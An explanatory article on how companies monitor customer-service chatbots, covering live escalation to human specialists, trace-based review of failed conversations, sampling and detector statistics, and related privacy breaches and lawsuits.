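# How customer-service chatbots are monitored: grouping failed conversations and passing hard cases to people

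## Customer-service assistants and the two monitoring loops around them

A customer-service assistant is an AI system that answers a company's customers, mostly by chat or email. It usually runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, with access to the company's documents and tools that look up orders or accounts. When it cannot help, it passes the customer to a specialist, a human employee who takes over conversations or reviews the ones that failed. Companies cannot have an employee follow every conversation, so they monitor in two ways. In the live loop, software checks a conversation as it happens and can bring in a specialist before it ends. In the review loop, software and people search finished conversations for recurring failures and then change the assistant.

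Only 7% of the 3,566 consumers and business customers surveyed by the research firm Gartner in February and March 2026 had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact, according to IT-Online's *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (2026). Use of company chatbots has shown no statistically significant change since 2022, but customers' use of outside AI tools for service problems nearly doubled in a year, according to IT-Online's *Customers prefer third-party GenAI that chatbots* (2026), which covers the same survey. The 7% figure combines old and new kinds of bot and relies on customers' memory. It does not measure how many companies run an assistant.

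### What happens to one message

Suppose a customer asks a shop whether she can still return boots she bought three weeks ago. The assistant first has to work out what she is asking for. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system in which a language model sorts each message into one of seven kinds of request, rewrites it as a search query and notes which facts about the customer the answer depends on. Processing stops at this step for messages that company policy bars the assistant from handling.

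For everything else, two lookups run in parallel. One searches a collection of frequently asked questions, by matching words and by similarity of meaning, and merges the results into a list of up to 50 entries, which a second model re-sorts. The other reads permitted fields from the customer's records and checks them against the company's rules. The language model receives the best entries and any matching rules, then chooses whether to answer from one of the entries, ask the customer a question or propose transferring her to a person. By design, ordinary program code limits how many clarifying questions the model may ask and decides whether a proposed transfer goes ahead.

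Other assistants follow no fixed order. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for a bank's referral program, in which customers earn a bonus for inviting friends. Its model can call seven tools, which are software functions for tasks such as fetching a customer's application or searching the bank's rules. It calls a tool, reads the result, and either calls another or finishes. Before answering, it drafts a reply, checks the draft against the evidence it has retrieved, and revises it. The surrounding software blocks a third identical call, so that the model cannot keep repeating a fruitless search, and ends any run at 16 requests to the model.

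This assistant transfers customers to a person when they ask for one, when they need something done that it has no authority to do, or when they reject its explanation and the dispute stays open. It does not transfer them just because a question is hard. Its seven tools can only read data. An assistant that can also cancel orders or pay refunds can take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers.

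Errors are probably easier to find in the fixed workflow, since every conversation passes through the same stages. When the model picks its own route, two customers with the same question may get their answers by different paths. With either design, the investigator needs the trace, which is the full record of a conversation: its messages, the documents retrieved, the tool calls, the software versions and the outcome.

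### The older bots and their logs

Earlier bots offered a menu of buttons or matched the customer's message to an "intent", one of a list of purposes such as cancelling an order. They used AI mostly to classify the message (Schloß, Gnewuch and Maedche, 2022, *Towards Designing a Conversation Mining System for Customer Service Chatbots*). They then sent a prewritten reply or began a fixed series of questions. A sample log in *Designing a Conversation Mining System for Customer Service Chatbots* (Schloß, Gutierrez Espitia and Gnewuch, 2023) shows how this could go wrong. The bot recognizes a cancellation with a score of 0.95 and asks for the order number. The customer doesn't know it, but the bot asks again, and the customer closes the dialogue and leaves an angry comment. Checking the intent or the score would not have revealed the problem, because the intent was right and the score was high.

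To find such conversations, people had to read logs. Managers had totals, such as the number of conversations, and could filter for messages with low scores, but neither revealed a misreading with a high score or a useless reply to a correctly recognized request. The 2022 paper calls this analysis "difficult and labor-intensive", and the size of its dataset, 91,678 conversations from 40 bots, suggests why. *Improving Conversations* (Kvale, Sell and colleagues, 2020), a chapter from the telecoms company Telenor and the research institute SINTEF, draws its lessons from this kind of manual reading. Two managers at an energy company told the 2022 team that they wanted fairly basic things from an automated system, such as seeing which requests the bot had handled completely and which conversations had gone to an employee. Neglected bots got worse over time, a decline known in the field as "bot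 rot".

Language models changed the kind of error to look for. With prewritten replies, a company could check every sentence its bot might ever send. A model that composes its own replies can put a false statement into a fluent sentence that nobody at the company has seen before. (The workflow that Wu and colleagues describe keeps some of the old safety, since its answers start from a stored entry.)

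Newer systems can make fewer mistakes than older ones. When Stoianov and colleagues tested their assistant against the bank's previous bot, a tree of prewritten dialogues, quality assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the assistant's reviewed interactions and in 25.9% of the old bot's. The share of conversations that closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. The company ran the test itself, on one referral program over eight days, so the size of the gap may differ at other firms.

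### Conversations, turns and concerns

It matters a good deal whether one counts conversations, turns or concerns. A conversation is the whole exchange, from the customer's first message until it closes. A turn is one customer message plus everything the assistant does in response. A concern is one thing the customer wants settled, and a conversation may include several. The boots customer, for example, might ask about a late parcel and then about her refund.

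The error rate depends on whether one counts turns or whole conversations. Wu and colleagues reran an early version of their assistant's instructions on 200 past conversations with 578 turns. The assistant got 89.8% of the turns right but only 79.0% of the conversations, because a conversation passed only if every turn in it did. A manager who takes "90% accurate" to mean 90% of customers will be too optimistic.

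Concerns are harder to count because they do not match the records one to one. If the assistant finds the parcel but mishandles the refund question, a single mark of "good" or "bad" for the whole conversation does not show which part went wrong. A concern can also span several conversations, as when a customer gives up and comes back the next day, so Stoianov and colleagues track repeat contact separately from closure. With the new assistant, 28.9% of contacts led to another within 48 hours, compared with 34.1% with the old bot. Some of those customers presumably had a new question, but the repeat contacts are still a reason not to count every closed conversation as a solved problem.

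### The live loop

Suppose an invented retailer's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day. Of these, 400 (4%) go badly, meaning the customer leaves with a wrong answer or an unsolved problem, whether or not anyone at the company notices. Twenty of those 400, or 0.2% of all conversations, involve a new fault. The retailer has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 and corrected its main policy page, but an old help article with the 30-day limit is still in the document collection. Some ways of asking about refunds lead the assistant to the old article, so it gives the wrong deadline. It tells the boots customer, at three weeks, that she has more than a week left, when her deadline passed a week earlier.

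While a conversation is still running, the live loop works roughly like this:

1. After each turn, software checks for signs of trouble, such as a customer who keeps rephrasing the same question.
2. If the signs are strong enough, or the customer asks for a person, or a company rule reserves the matter for staff, the software starts an escalation, the transfer of the live conversation from the assistant to a specialist.
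3. The software sends the specialist the conversation so far, or a summary of it.
4. The specialist takes over and tries to settle the concern.

At Alibaba, algorithms flagged risky chats, but the workers who supervised the AI could also step in on their own judgment, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) lists three commercial products with built-in features for transferring a chat to a person: Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the specialist in the same email thread. These examples show that the text reaches the specialist, but not that the specialist has understood it. In the Gartner survey, 87% of customers called access to a human essential when a company uses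 generative AI in its customer service.

In the case of the refund fault, the boots customer thanks the assistant and leaves, so nothing triggers the live loop. Another customer the same day remembers seeing "14 days" on his order confirmation. He objects, gets the 30-day answer again and asks for a person. The specialist looks up the current policy, gives him the right date and perhaps accepts a late return as a courtesy. This fixes the problem for him, but the old article is still in the collection, and the next customer whose question leads to it will get the same wrong deadline.

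### The review loop

The review loop starts once conversations are over, and it takes longer:

1. The system stores the trace of each conversation.
2. Automatic checks put a flag on some traces, a mark saying that the conversation probably went badly.
3. Software gathers similar flagged conversations into clusters.
4. A reviewer reads examples from a cluster and judges whether they share a cause, in other words whether they belong to one failure type.
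5. An editor or engineer changes whatever produced the failure, which may be a document, a rule, the search, the model's instructions or the model itself.
6. The team reruns the changed assistant on stored conversations, to see whether the fault has gone and whether anything else has broken.
7. The company releases the change and watches for the fault to return.

At the retailer, one of the 20 daily conversations might be flagged because a specialist had to correct the date, and another because the customer came back angry about a rejected return. If these and a few similar ones land in the same cluster, a reviewer can open the traces and see that each answer cites the same old article. An editor deletes it, engineers rerun the refund questions, and from the next release onward the assistant answers "14 days". This doesn't help the boots customer unless the retailer also uses its traces to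 find the people it misled and honors the deadline it gave them. The review loop also does little for one-off mistakes. Only the live loop can fix those, and each fix takes a specialist's time.

A real case from the bank is close to the refund example. Stoianov and colleagues had a program compare human operators' past replies with the documents available to the assistant. One operator had told a customer that a status would update within 96 hours. The program found no document with that rule, so an editor added it. Here the deadline was missing rather than out of date, and the search started from operators' replies rather than a failed conversation with the assistant. In a check on 100 examples, about a third of the gaps the program reported were not real, which is a good reason to have an editor review them before anyone changes a document.

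Wu and colleagues give people the same role. Traces from their live system go into review queues and test sets, but never trigger automatic changes to rules or documents while the assistant is serving customers. This slows repairs, but the company can see who approved a change and can undo it.

Their system also joins the two loops at the moment of transfer. The specialist who takes over sees the customer's question, the assistant's attempted reply, and the entries and rules it had to choose from. The specialist marks the entry that would have answered the question, and engineers can use that correction to improve the ranking. If no entry fits, the trace goes to the people who maintain the documents or the search. One transfer can therefore help the waiting customer and, later, others with the same question.

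### Who does the work

Support staff do most of the work in the live loop, and increasingly do some of the labeling for the review loop. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had support staff at Airbnb record during their normal work which of two replies they preferred, whether they had adopted a suggested reply and why, whether the retrieved material was relevant, and what knowledge was missing. These labels come from people who know the customers' problems, but recording them takes time that staff could spend answering customers.

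A wider group makes the repairs. At the bank, content editors rewrite documents, and if no written rule exists, they first ask the responsible department. Back-end developers extend the tools, another developer revises the model's instructions, and professional assessors grade samples of live conversations. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a company with more than 100 million users, likewise has people revise its assistants' instructions step by step and combines this with grading by language models.

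Some companies don't employ such people themselves. In the 2022 study by Schloß and colleagues, an outside developer built the 40 bots for energy companies, whose own managers then ran them. That split can make problems harder to fix. If the invented retailer had bought its assistant from a vendor, the vendor's engineer would see from the trace of the boots conversation that the assistant had quoted its source correctly, but it would take someone at the retailer to notice that the source was out of date.

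## What is recorded and which conversations get reviewed

The vendor's engineer can see that the assistant quoted its source correctly only if the trace includes that source. A transcript, which holds just the messages, does not. A useful trace keeps more, and each field answers a question that someone will ask later:

| What the trace keeps | The later question |
|---|---|
| Messages, with times | What did the customer ask, and what did the assistant tell her? |
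| Retrieved documents, with their versions, scores and ranks | Did the search find the right text, and how high did it place it? |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | Did the assistant look up the right order and get correct data back? |
| Versions of the model and its instructions | Did the fault start with a particular release? |
| Transfers, with the trigger and what the specialist did | Why did a person step in, and what did that person correct? |
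| Later contacts from the same customer | Did the problem come back after the chat closed? |

Many logs hold less than this. *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic* (Prakash, 2026) gives a simple example record containing the user's message, the reply, the time, the model version, the route (such as customer support), the type of user and any safety flags. Reviewers can use these fields to group similar conversations and check whether a new model made things worse. They couldn't use them to explain the invented retailer's refund fault, because the record lists no documents.

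The transcript of the boots conversation contains a false statement, that the customer has 30 days to return them. Several faults could have caused it. The search may have returned only the old help article, which the assistant quoted accurately. It may have returned the corrected policy page, which the assistant misread, perhaps by picking up a 30-day limit for exchanges. Or it may have found nothing useful, and the model supplied a common refund period instead. The customer would see the same sentence in each case, but deleting the old article would fix only the first fault.

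The trace also has to include the document as it stood that day. If it holds only a link and an editor has since corrected the document, the investigator will read "14 days" and wrongly conclude that the model misread a correct document.

It also helps to record where each search result ranked. In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, every entry offered to the language model has a fixed ID and a record of the search method that found it, its scores and its position in the list. Using these records for 309 past queries, they found that the right entry was among the top 50 for 96.76% of queries but in first place for only 56.31%. For about 40% of the queries, then, the search found the right entry but ranked another above it. Switching to a different language model changed the accuracy of the final choice by less than one percentage point. A team with only transcripts would have seen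 the wrong answers but not the rankings, and might well have paid for a bigger model.

The last field in the table is easy to leave out, because the later contact may come by phone or email and be recorded in another system. Companies also tend to count repeat contacts only within a set period, such as seven days. The boots customer might post her boots back a week after the chat and hear of the rejection a week after that, so a seven-day window would miss any contact she then made about it.

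### Choosing what to read

At three minutes each, reading all 10,000 of the retailer's daily conversations would take 500 hours. Software can go through them all, but the cost varies widely by method. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) compares several ways to sort the records of AI systems. Searching for a fixed pattern, such as an error message, costs almost nothing but finds only the records that contain it. A large language model can judge every record by its meaning, but Dar considers this prohibitive at production volumes because of cost, delay and providers' limits on requests. Some commercial tools therefore have the model read only a sample. Dar is presenting a cheaper tool of his own, built for millions of steps, which is a larger job than the retailer's 10,000 short chats a day.

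Even if a company can afford to have software review every conversation, the review measures how often the software flags a conversation, which may differ from how often conversations go badly. An LLM judge, a language model that grades conversations against written criteria, could easily pass the boots conversation, since the chatbot's answer is clear and matches its source.

Reading only flagged conversations finds the most failures per hour of work, but it can't produce a failure rate because nobody reads the rest. If flags depend on customers complaining, reviewers will see the conversation with the man who remembered "14 days" but miss the one with the boots customer, who said thank you. Changing the flagging software would also change the number of failures found, even if the assistant stayed the same.

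A random sample avoids this because every conversation has the same chance of selection, whether or not anything looked wrong. If reviewers read 200 of the retailer's conversations a day, they should find about 8 bad ones, or 4%. The daily count will usually vary by chance between 3 and 14, so a single day's estimate could be from 1.5% to 7%. Reviewing 1,400 conversations over a week narrows that to roughly 3% to 5%. The estimate is unbiased only as far as the reviewers recognize failures. A reviewer who doesn't know that the refund period has changed will mark the boots conversation as good.

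A fair comparison of two assistants also requires samples with similar shares of flagged conversations. After launch, Wu and colleagues used the same criteria to review equally sized samples of live conversations from their new system and its predecessor. They rated 89.52% of the new system's conversations correct, compared with 79.00% of the predecessor's. If one sample had contained more flagged conversations than the other, its score would have been lower for that reason alone, even though the samples were the same size.

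Random samples often miss rare faults. The refund fault affects 0.2% of the retailer's conversations, so a random sample of 200 a day has about a 33% chance of including it on a given day (1 − 0.998^200). Over a week, during which the assistant misleads 140 customers, the chance rises to about 94%. One example may not be enough, because a reviewer could mistake a single wrong date for a one-off slip. The chance of seeing at least two in a week is about 77%.

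A sample with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. By the rule of three, if *n* random conversations contain no failure of some kind, reviewers can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. For 300 conversations that limit is 1%, because a fault with a true rate of 1% would be absent from 300 random conversations about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049). At the retailer, 1% means 100 customers a day. To show that a fault is rarer than 0.2%, reviewers would need to read about 1,500 conversations without finding a case, which would take more than a week.

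Stratified sampling gets some of the benefits of both approaches. The team divides the conversations into groups, or strata, draws a random sample from each, and then weights the results by the size of each group. Suppose the retailer's software flags 500 conversations a day, and reviewers read 100 of those and 100 of the others:

| Group | Conversations | Read | Bad ones found | Estimated bad ones in the group |
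|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 100 | 2 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 52 | 440 |

Dividing 52 by 200 would give a failure rate of 26%, which is far too high because the reviewers deliberately read a disproportionate number of flagged conversations. The weighted estimate is 4.4%, close to the true 4%. It is about as precise as the estimate from a plain random sample of 200, and the reviewers get 52 failures to learn from instead of 8. Its weakness is the unflagged group, where each conversation read stands for 95, so one more failure there would raise the estimate by almost a percentage point.

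Leaving out the weighting is an easy mistake. In one demonstration, Prakash draws 500 examples from ToxicChat, a public collection of conversations with AI, with equal numbers of harmless messages, toxic messages and attempts to get around a model's rules. This sample is a sensible way to get enough of each kind to study, but its proportions don't reflect how common each kind is in real use.

The groups can also be topics. If 500 of the retailer's daily conversations concern refunds, the new fault affects 4% of them, and reading 75 at random gives a 95% chance of finding it. Reaching the same chance with conversations drawn from all topics means reading about 1,500. However, someone first has to suspect that the fault is in refund conversations.

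### Personal data and how long to keep it

Traces contain names, addresses, order histories and anything else customers type. Prakash recommends removing or masking personal data before analysis and limiting access to authorized people. Dar's tool, by contrast, lets the whole team search the full text of every step. His data came from his company's own systems and public sources, but a retailer that copied his setup would give every engineer on the project access to its customers' messages.

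Redaction makes the reviewer's work harder. If the software removes every date from the boots conversation, the reviewer can still see the wrong "30 days" but can't tell what harm it might do. A customer one week after purchase can still get a refund, but could lose it by trusting the later deadline and waiting. The boots customer, at three weeks, had already missed the real deadline, so the error leads her to send back boots that the retailer will reject. Replacing the purchase date with "21 days before this chat" would hide the date but still show the reviewer how long ago she bought them.

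Names and account numbers raise a similar problem, because if the software deletes them, nobody can link a customer's second contact to the first. It can instead replace each one with a code that stays the same across conversations. Prakash suggests such codes for some kinds of analysis, but warns that matching by user is unreliable anyway, since one person may have several accounts. Redaction software also makes mistakes. It can miss a misspelled surname or remove a product name that looks like a person's. Another option is to show analysts only summaries of many conversations, which protects individuals but removes the detail needed to trace a wrong answer to its source.

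In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all of this data. A company needs a legal ground for using personal data. It must tell customers what it uses the data for and who receives it, collect no more than the purpose requires, and keep it no longer than necessary. If a company replaces names with codes but holds the key to those codes, the law still applies. Customers can also ask for a copy of their data and, in many circumstances, for its deletion, so the company must be able to find each customer's data in its records.

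The GDPR does not set a number of days for keeping a chat, but deleting chats early makes it harder to find customers who were given wrong information. Suppose the refund fault misleads 1,200 customers over 60 days before anyone notices. If the retailer deletes its traces after 30 days, it can find only the last 600. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full text fairly early and keep counts, software versions and reviewers' verdicts for longer, though the other 600 customers would still not receive a correction. Prakash also advises storing a few typical conversations for each group of failures, so that people can check later what the group's label meant. Those examples need especially careful redaction because they would be kept past the normal deletion date.

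### The theft of support cases in 2025

Redacting the copy that analysts see doesn't protect the original. In August 2025, attackers copied customer records from many companies through Drift, a product that powers AI chatbots on corporate websites. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, the attackers had entered the development platform of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June. There they stole OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without a password. The tokens connected Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

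Google's security researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). The theft lasted from August 8 until at least August 18. On August 20, Salesloft told customers to renew the connection between Drift and Salesforce, without mentioning that the tokens had already been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google warned the public six days later.

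Cloudflare, an internet security company, was one of the victims. The attackers took customers' contact details and the subject lines and text of support correspondence, according to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025). They copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, Salesforce Ben reports. Cloudflare doesn't ask for passwords or access keys in support messages, but customers sometimes paste them in, so the company told customers to treat anything they had shared that way as compromised. It also found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, according to Geekflare's *Cloudflare Confirms Data Breach After Salesloft Drift Attack*.

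The stolen text came from support cases, and the reports on Cloudflare do not describe a theft of chatbot transcripts. But a store of chatbot traces carries much the same risk, because it holds the same kind of message and often connects to several vendors. Removing passwords and keys before storage would have made the stolen text less useful, and deleting it sooner would have left less to steal.

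### Wiretap suits against AI vendors

Companies often send customer conversations to an outside vendor that runs the assistant or analyzes the records. In the United States, this has led to lawsuits under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a decades-old wiretapping law. Section 631 of the law concerns third parties who listen in, so much depends on whether the vendor counts as one. Some judges treat a vendor as an extension of its client, like a rented tape recorder. Others treat it as a third party if it is capable of using the conversations for its own benefit.

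In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers sued over Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which companies use for customer service calls. A federal court in Northern California applied the capability test in February 2025 and let the case go ahead, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). But in October 2026 the judge dismissed the claims over calls to Home Depot and sent people who had called Verizon, Uber and Discover to arbitration, according to Eslinger's *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* (2026).

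The judge ordered arbitration partly because of the consent issue. The plaintiffs had argued in August that Google could not rely on its clients' privacy policies for consent, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). The judge held that plaintiffs must establish lack of consent, and that the court would have to read those policies to decide that question, as The National Law Review's *GOOGLE ARBITRATION VICTORY IN CIPA LITIGATION* explains. The policies were part of customer agreements with arbitration clauses, so Google could use those clauses even though it had not signed the agreements.

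*Taylor v. ConverseNow* concerned an AI system that took phone orders for restaurants, including Domino's. The plaintiff alleged that ConverseNow recorded her name, address and card details without her consent and used such calls to improve its product. ConverseNow replied that there is "no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". The judge called this argument flippant and let the case proceed in August 2025, according to Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*. The company agreed to settle in June 2026, according to MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026).

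The suit closest to the review loop is against the analytics company Invoca, whose software allegedly searches customer calls for phrases and signs of emotion, then gives the client dashboards and searchable transcripts. A court in Southern California let that case continue in November 2025, again under the capability test (Farley and Saladrigas, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, 2026). Two months later, an Illinois court dismissed a similar federal Wiretap Act claim against the phone company RingCentral because the AI analysis was part of the service RingCentral normally provides. The plaintiff filed an amended complaint in February 2026, alleging that the AI tools are an optional extra and that RingCentral trains its own models on the calls (Sheppard Mullin, *When AI Answers The Phone*, 2026).

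The rulings that let these cases continue decided only that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, could break the law. They also concern phone calls, although Holland & Knight's *The Wave Continues To Build* notes that earlier wiretap suits targeted chatbots. In September 2026, California amended the act to end private suits over certain kinds of website tracking. The National Law Review's *California Narrows CIPA Litigation* reports that private suits are still allowed under the wiretapping sections.

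A company choosing a monitoring vendor is probably safer if the contract bars the vendor from using conversations for its own purposes and customers get clear notice. Farley and Saladrigas warn that "this call may be recorded" may not be enough notice when an outside company's AI analyzes the call as it happens.

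## Finding the conversations that went badly

A trace records what happened in a conversation, but not whether the customer got what she came for. To estimate that, the review loop uses signs such as a low rating, a second contact or a failed lookup, or software that analyzes the text. Every method misses some failures and flags some conversations that went fine, and the only way to find out how often is for people to read the conversations.

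### What customers do after a bad answer

A low rating is the most direct sign that a conversation went badly, but it only catches customers who know the answer was useless and care enough to fill in the survey. Most don't, and those who do may not be typical. According to *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), customers who answered one company's survey gave an average rating of 3.62 out of 5, while a model that scored transcripts estimated an average of 2.91 for the majority who didn't answer. Part of that gap could be model error, since those customers left no ratings to check the estimate against.

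Customer ratings also differ from an expert reviewer's judgment. A customer who is correctly told she missed the refund deadline may give one star, while the boots customer would probably have given five on the day of her chat. A reviewer who checked both chats against the current policy would reverse the two ratings.

A repeat contact is called a retrial if the customer comes back with the same problem within the set period. Retrials identify customers who left politely and later found that the answer didn't work. Software has to link the two contacts and decide whether they are about the same problem. This method misses customers who gave up for good, and it detects a failure only after the customer returns.

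Rephrased questions are an earlier sign that a conversation is going badly. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, studied 555 real conversations with a system that books appointments and directs people to the right department. About 8% of the users' messages nearly repeated another, compared with 2.1% in a research dataset from a controlled setting. Repetition can mean that the assistant doesn't understand the customer, but customers also repeat themselves when they calmly turn down four appointment times in a row.

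A request for a person is a clearer sign, but reviewers can't rely on it alone to find conversations that went badly. Some customers ask for a person in their first message because they never wanted a bot, and others stay frustrated to the end without asking.

Abandonment, where the customer stops replying, is the hardest sign to read, because she may have given up or she may have got her answer. Where she stopped can help show which. Leaving straight after an answer could mean either, but leaving when the bot has asked for an order number a second time looks much more like a failure. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues considered hang-ups and requests for a person too noisy to use as labels, so they had three experts read the conversations instead.

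### Errors that the software logs

A timeout, a failed order lookup or an empty search result leaves a record that needs no interpretation. These records are very easy to search and reveal outages quickly. But the assistant may retry a failed tool and succeed without the customer noticing. A tool can also run without an error and return the wrong document, and the retailer's refund fault produces no tool error.

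One company's test results suggest that such errors cover little of what goes wrong. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate fails a test conversation only if the assistant crashes, returns nothing or breaks a fixed rule. In one set of 381 test conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the assistant returned no reply. In another 144, the assistant did reply and an LLM judge wrote a note about the quality of the conversation, but the gate passed them all.

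When older bots couldn't match a message to any intent, they sent a stock reply, which analysts can also search for in the logs. Braggaar, Kunneman and van Miltenburg (2025), in *Analyzing Patterns of Conversational Breakdown in Human-Chatbot Customer Service Conversations*, did this with 108,141 conversations from a Dutch public-transport company, recorded between January 2021 and January 2022. They treated two stock replies as signs of a breakdown, a request to rephrase and an offer to connect the customer to an employee, and did not label failures by hand. At least one of these replies appeared in 9,591 conversations, about 9%.

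They then compared the 11,913 customer messages that came just before such a reply with 11,913 messages from conversations that contained neither. The messages before a breakdown averaged 16.7 words, against 9.2 in the comparison group, and had about twice as many typos. Common Dutch words missing from the bot's training examples appeared about three times as often, and old-fashioned words nearly three times as often. But all the differences were small compared with the variation within each group. The largest was 0.28 standard deviations, so a long or misspelled message is a weak reason to flag a conversation.

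Some of the difference may also come from how the researchers chose the comparison messages. They took these from a customer's first three turns, while breakdowns could happen anywhere in a conversation and came at turn 13 on average. Nobody checked that the bot had understood the comparison messages.

A bigger limit is that a stock reply marks only non-understanding, where the bot finds no meaning in the message. If the bot picks the wrong meaning and answers the wrong question, the log looks normal. Braggaar and colleagues expect breakdowns to be harder to spot in assistants built on large language models. They are surely right, because such an assistant can produce a fluent answer to almost anything.

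### Deflection and resolution

Many companies track the deflection rate, which is the share of conversations that never reach a person, whether or not the assistant solved the problem. Companies only need to count transfers to calculate it, so it can seem to make finding the failed conversations unnecessary.

At the invented retailer, the boots customer raises the deflection rate even though the assistant misled her. The man who remembered "14 days" ends up with the right answer, but his conversation lowers the rate. If all 400 of the day's bad conversations ended without a transfer, the rate would be the same as if the assistant had solved all 400. The retailer could also raise the rate by making the button for reaching a person harder to find.

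A measure of real resolution has to start from the customer's concern and check what became of it:

- For an action, such as a refund or a change of address, the company's own records should show that it happened.
- For information, someone has to compare the answer with the policy in force that day, which may differ from the document the assistant read.
- The company has to wait out the retrial period before it counts the concern as settled.
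- Correct transfers need a category of their own, because an assistant that recognizes its limits hasn't failed.
- Customers who vanish midway count as unknown unless the company follows up with a random sample of them.

Measuring resolution takes more work than counting transfers. It is also slower, since with a seven-day retrial period Monday's figure isn't final until the next Monday. Deflection and resolution can move in opposite directions. For example, if the retailer's assistant stops transferring customers it can't help, deflection rises and resolution falls.

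### Precision, recall and false alarms

Three numbers measure how well a detector finds bad conversations. Recall is the share of bad conversations it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good conversations it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are bad.

Suppose the retailer runs a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, which makes it more sensitive than the one in the sampling example. On a day with 10,000 conversations, 400 of them bad, the results look like this:

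| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Good | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Precision is 320 out of 800, or 40%. Most flags are wrong even though the detector wrongly flags only one good conversation in 20, because good conversations outnumber bad ones 24 to 1. Reviewing the flagged conversations at three minutes each would take 40 hours, including 24 hours on good conversations.

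Overall accuracy hides this. The detector is right about 94.4% of conversations, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 96%.

Precision is even lower for rarer faults. A detector for wrong refund deadlines with the same error rates would catch 16 of the 20 daily cases but also flag 499 of the other 9,980 conversations, so only 3% of its flags would be correct. To make half its flags correct, the retailer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.16%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) similarly concludes that in content moderation, where violations are also rare, the false-positive rate distorts the measured total far more than imperfect recall does.

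The flagged share is therefore a bad estimate of the failure rate. The retailer's detector flags 8% of conversations when 4% are bad. But if the company knows the detector's error rates, it can work backwards. The flagged share is the sum of the bad conversations that the detector catches and the good ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

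Solving for the true rate, and writing specificity for 1 minus the false-positive rate, gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the retailer, that is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978, in a paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval, because a company has to estimate recall and specificity from conversations that people have labeled. If the retailer labels 100 bad conversations and 100 good ones, the interval around its 4% estimate runs from zero to about 9%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, where an error of one percentage point means 96 more or fewer false flags a day. Labeling 1,000 good conversations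 and 100 bad ones narrows the interval to about 2% to 6%. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot set first, then splitting the remaining labels unevenly in this way.

If people read a random sample of 1,100 conversations, the estimate would be slightly better, at roughly 3% to 5%. A company that wants to know its failure rate just once may not need a detector. A detector is more useful for repeated estimates, because the retailer can apply the same error rates to flags from later days and months, as long as those rates hold.

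If all 100 bad conversations come from those the detector flagged, its recall will look perfect, because it caught every one of them. Finding 100 by reading conversations at random means going through about 2,500.

The formula also needs a reasonably good detector. Its denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is 0.75 for the retailer. If recall fell to 30%, the denominator would be 0.25, and any error in the flagged share would be four times as large in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a detector flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true share is.

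### Software that reads the text

The simplest text detector is a list of words. The booking company in the study by Hernandez Caralt and colleagues flagged conversations that contained profanity, insults or plainly negative words. Every flag was right, but the list caught only 1% of the conversations the three experts had marked as frustrated. Users typed or said about three words at a time and mostly didn't swear.

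Some classifiers trained on labeled examples look for negative sentiment in the text, and others use features of the conversation. Sentiment models did badly here, partly because the bot's apologies made whole conversations look negative. The researchers also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, with written instructions alone and with two examples added.

Roughly a third of the conversations in this study were frustrated, far more than the retailer's 4%. The last two columns of this table show what would happen if each method kept the same error rates at the retailer and frustration meant the same thing as failure, which are both generous assumptions:

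| Method | Recall | Precision in the study | Flags a day at the retailer | Precision at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment model, last message only | 58% | 51% | 2,920 | 8% |
| Classifier using conversation features | 46% | 78% | 860 | 21% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 96% | 74% | 2,020 | 19% |
| GPT-4o, with two examples | 66% | 92% | 550 | 48% |

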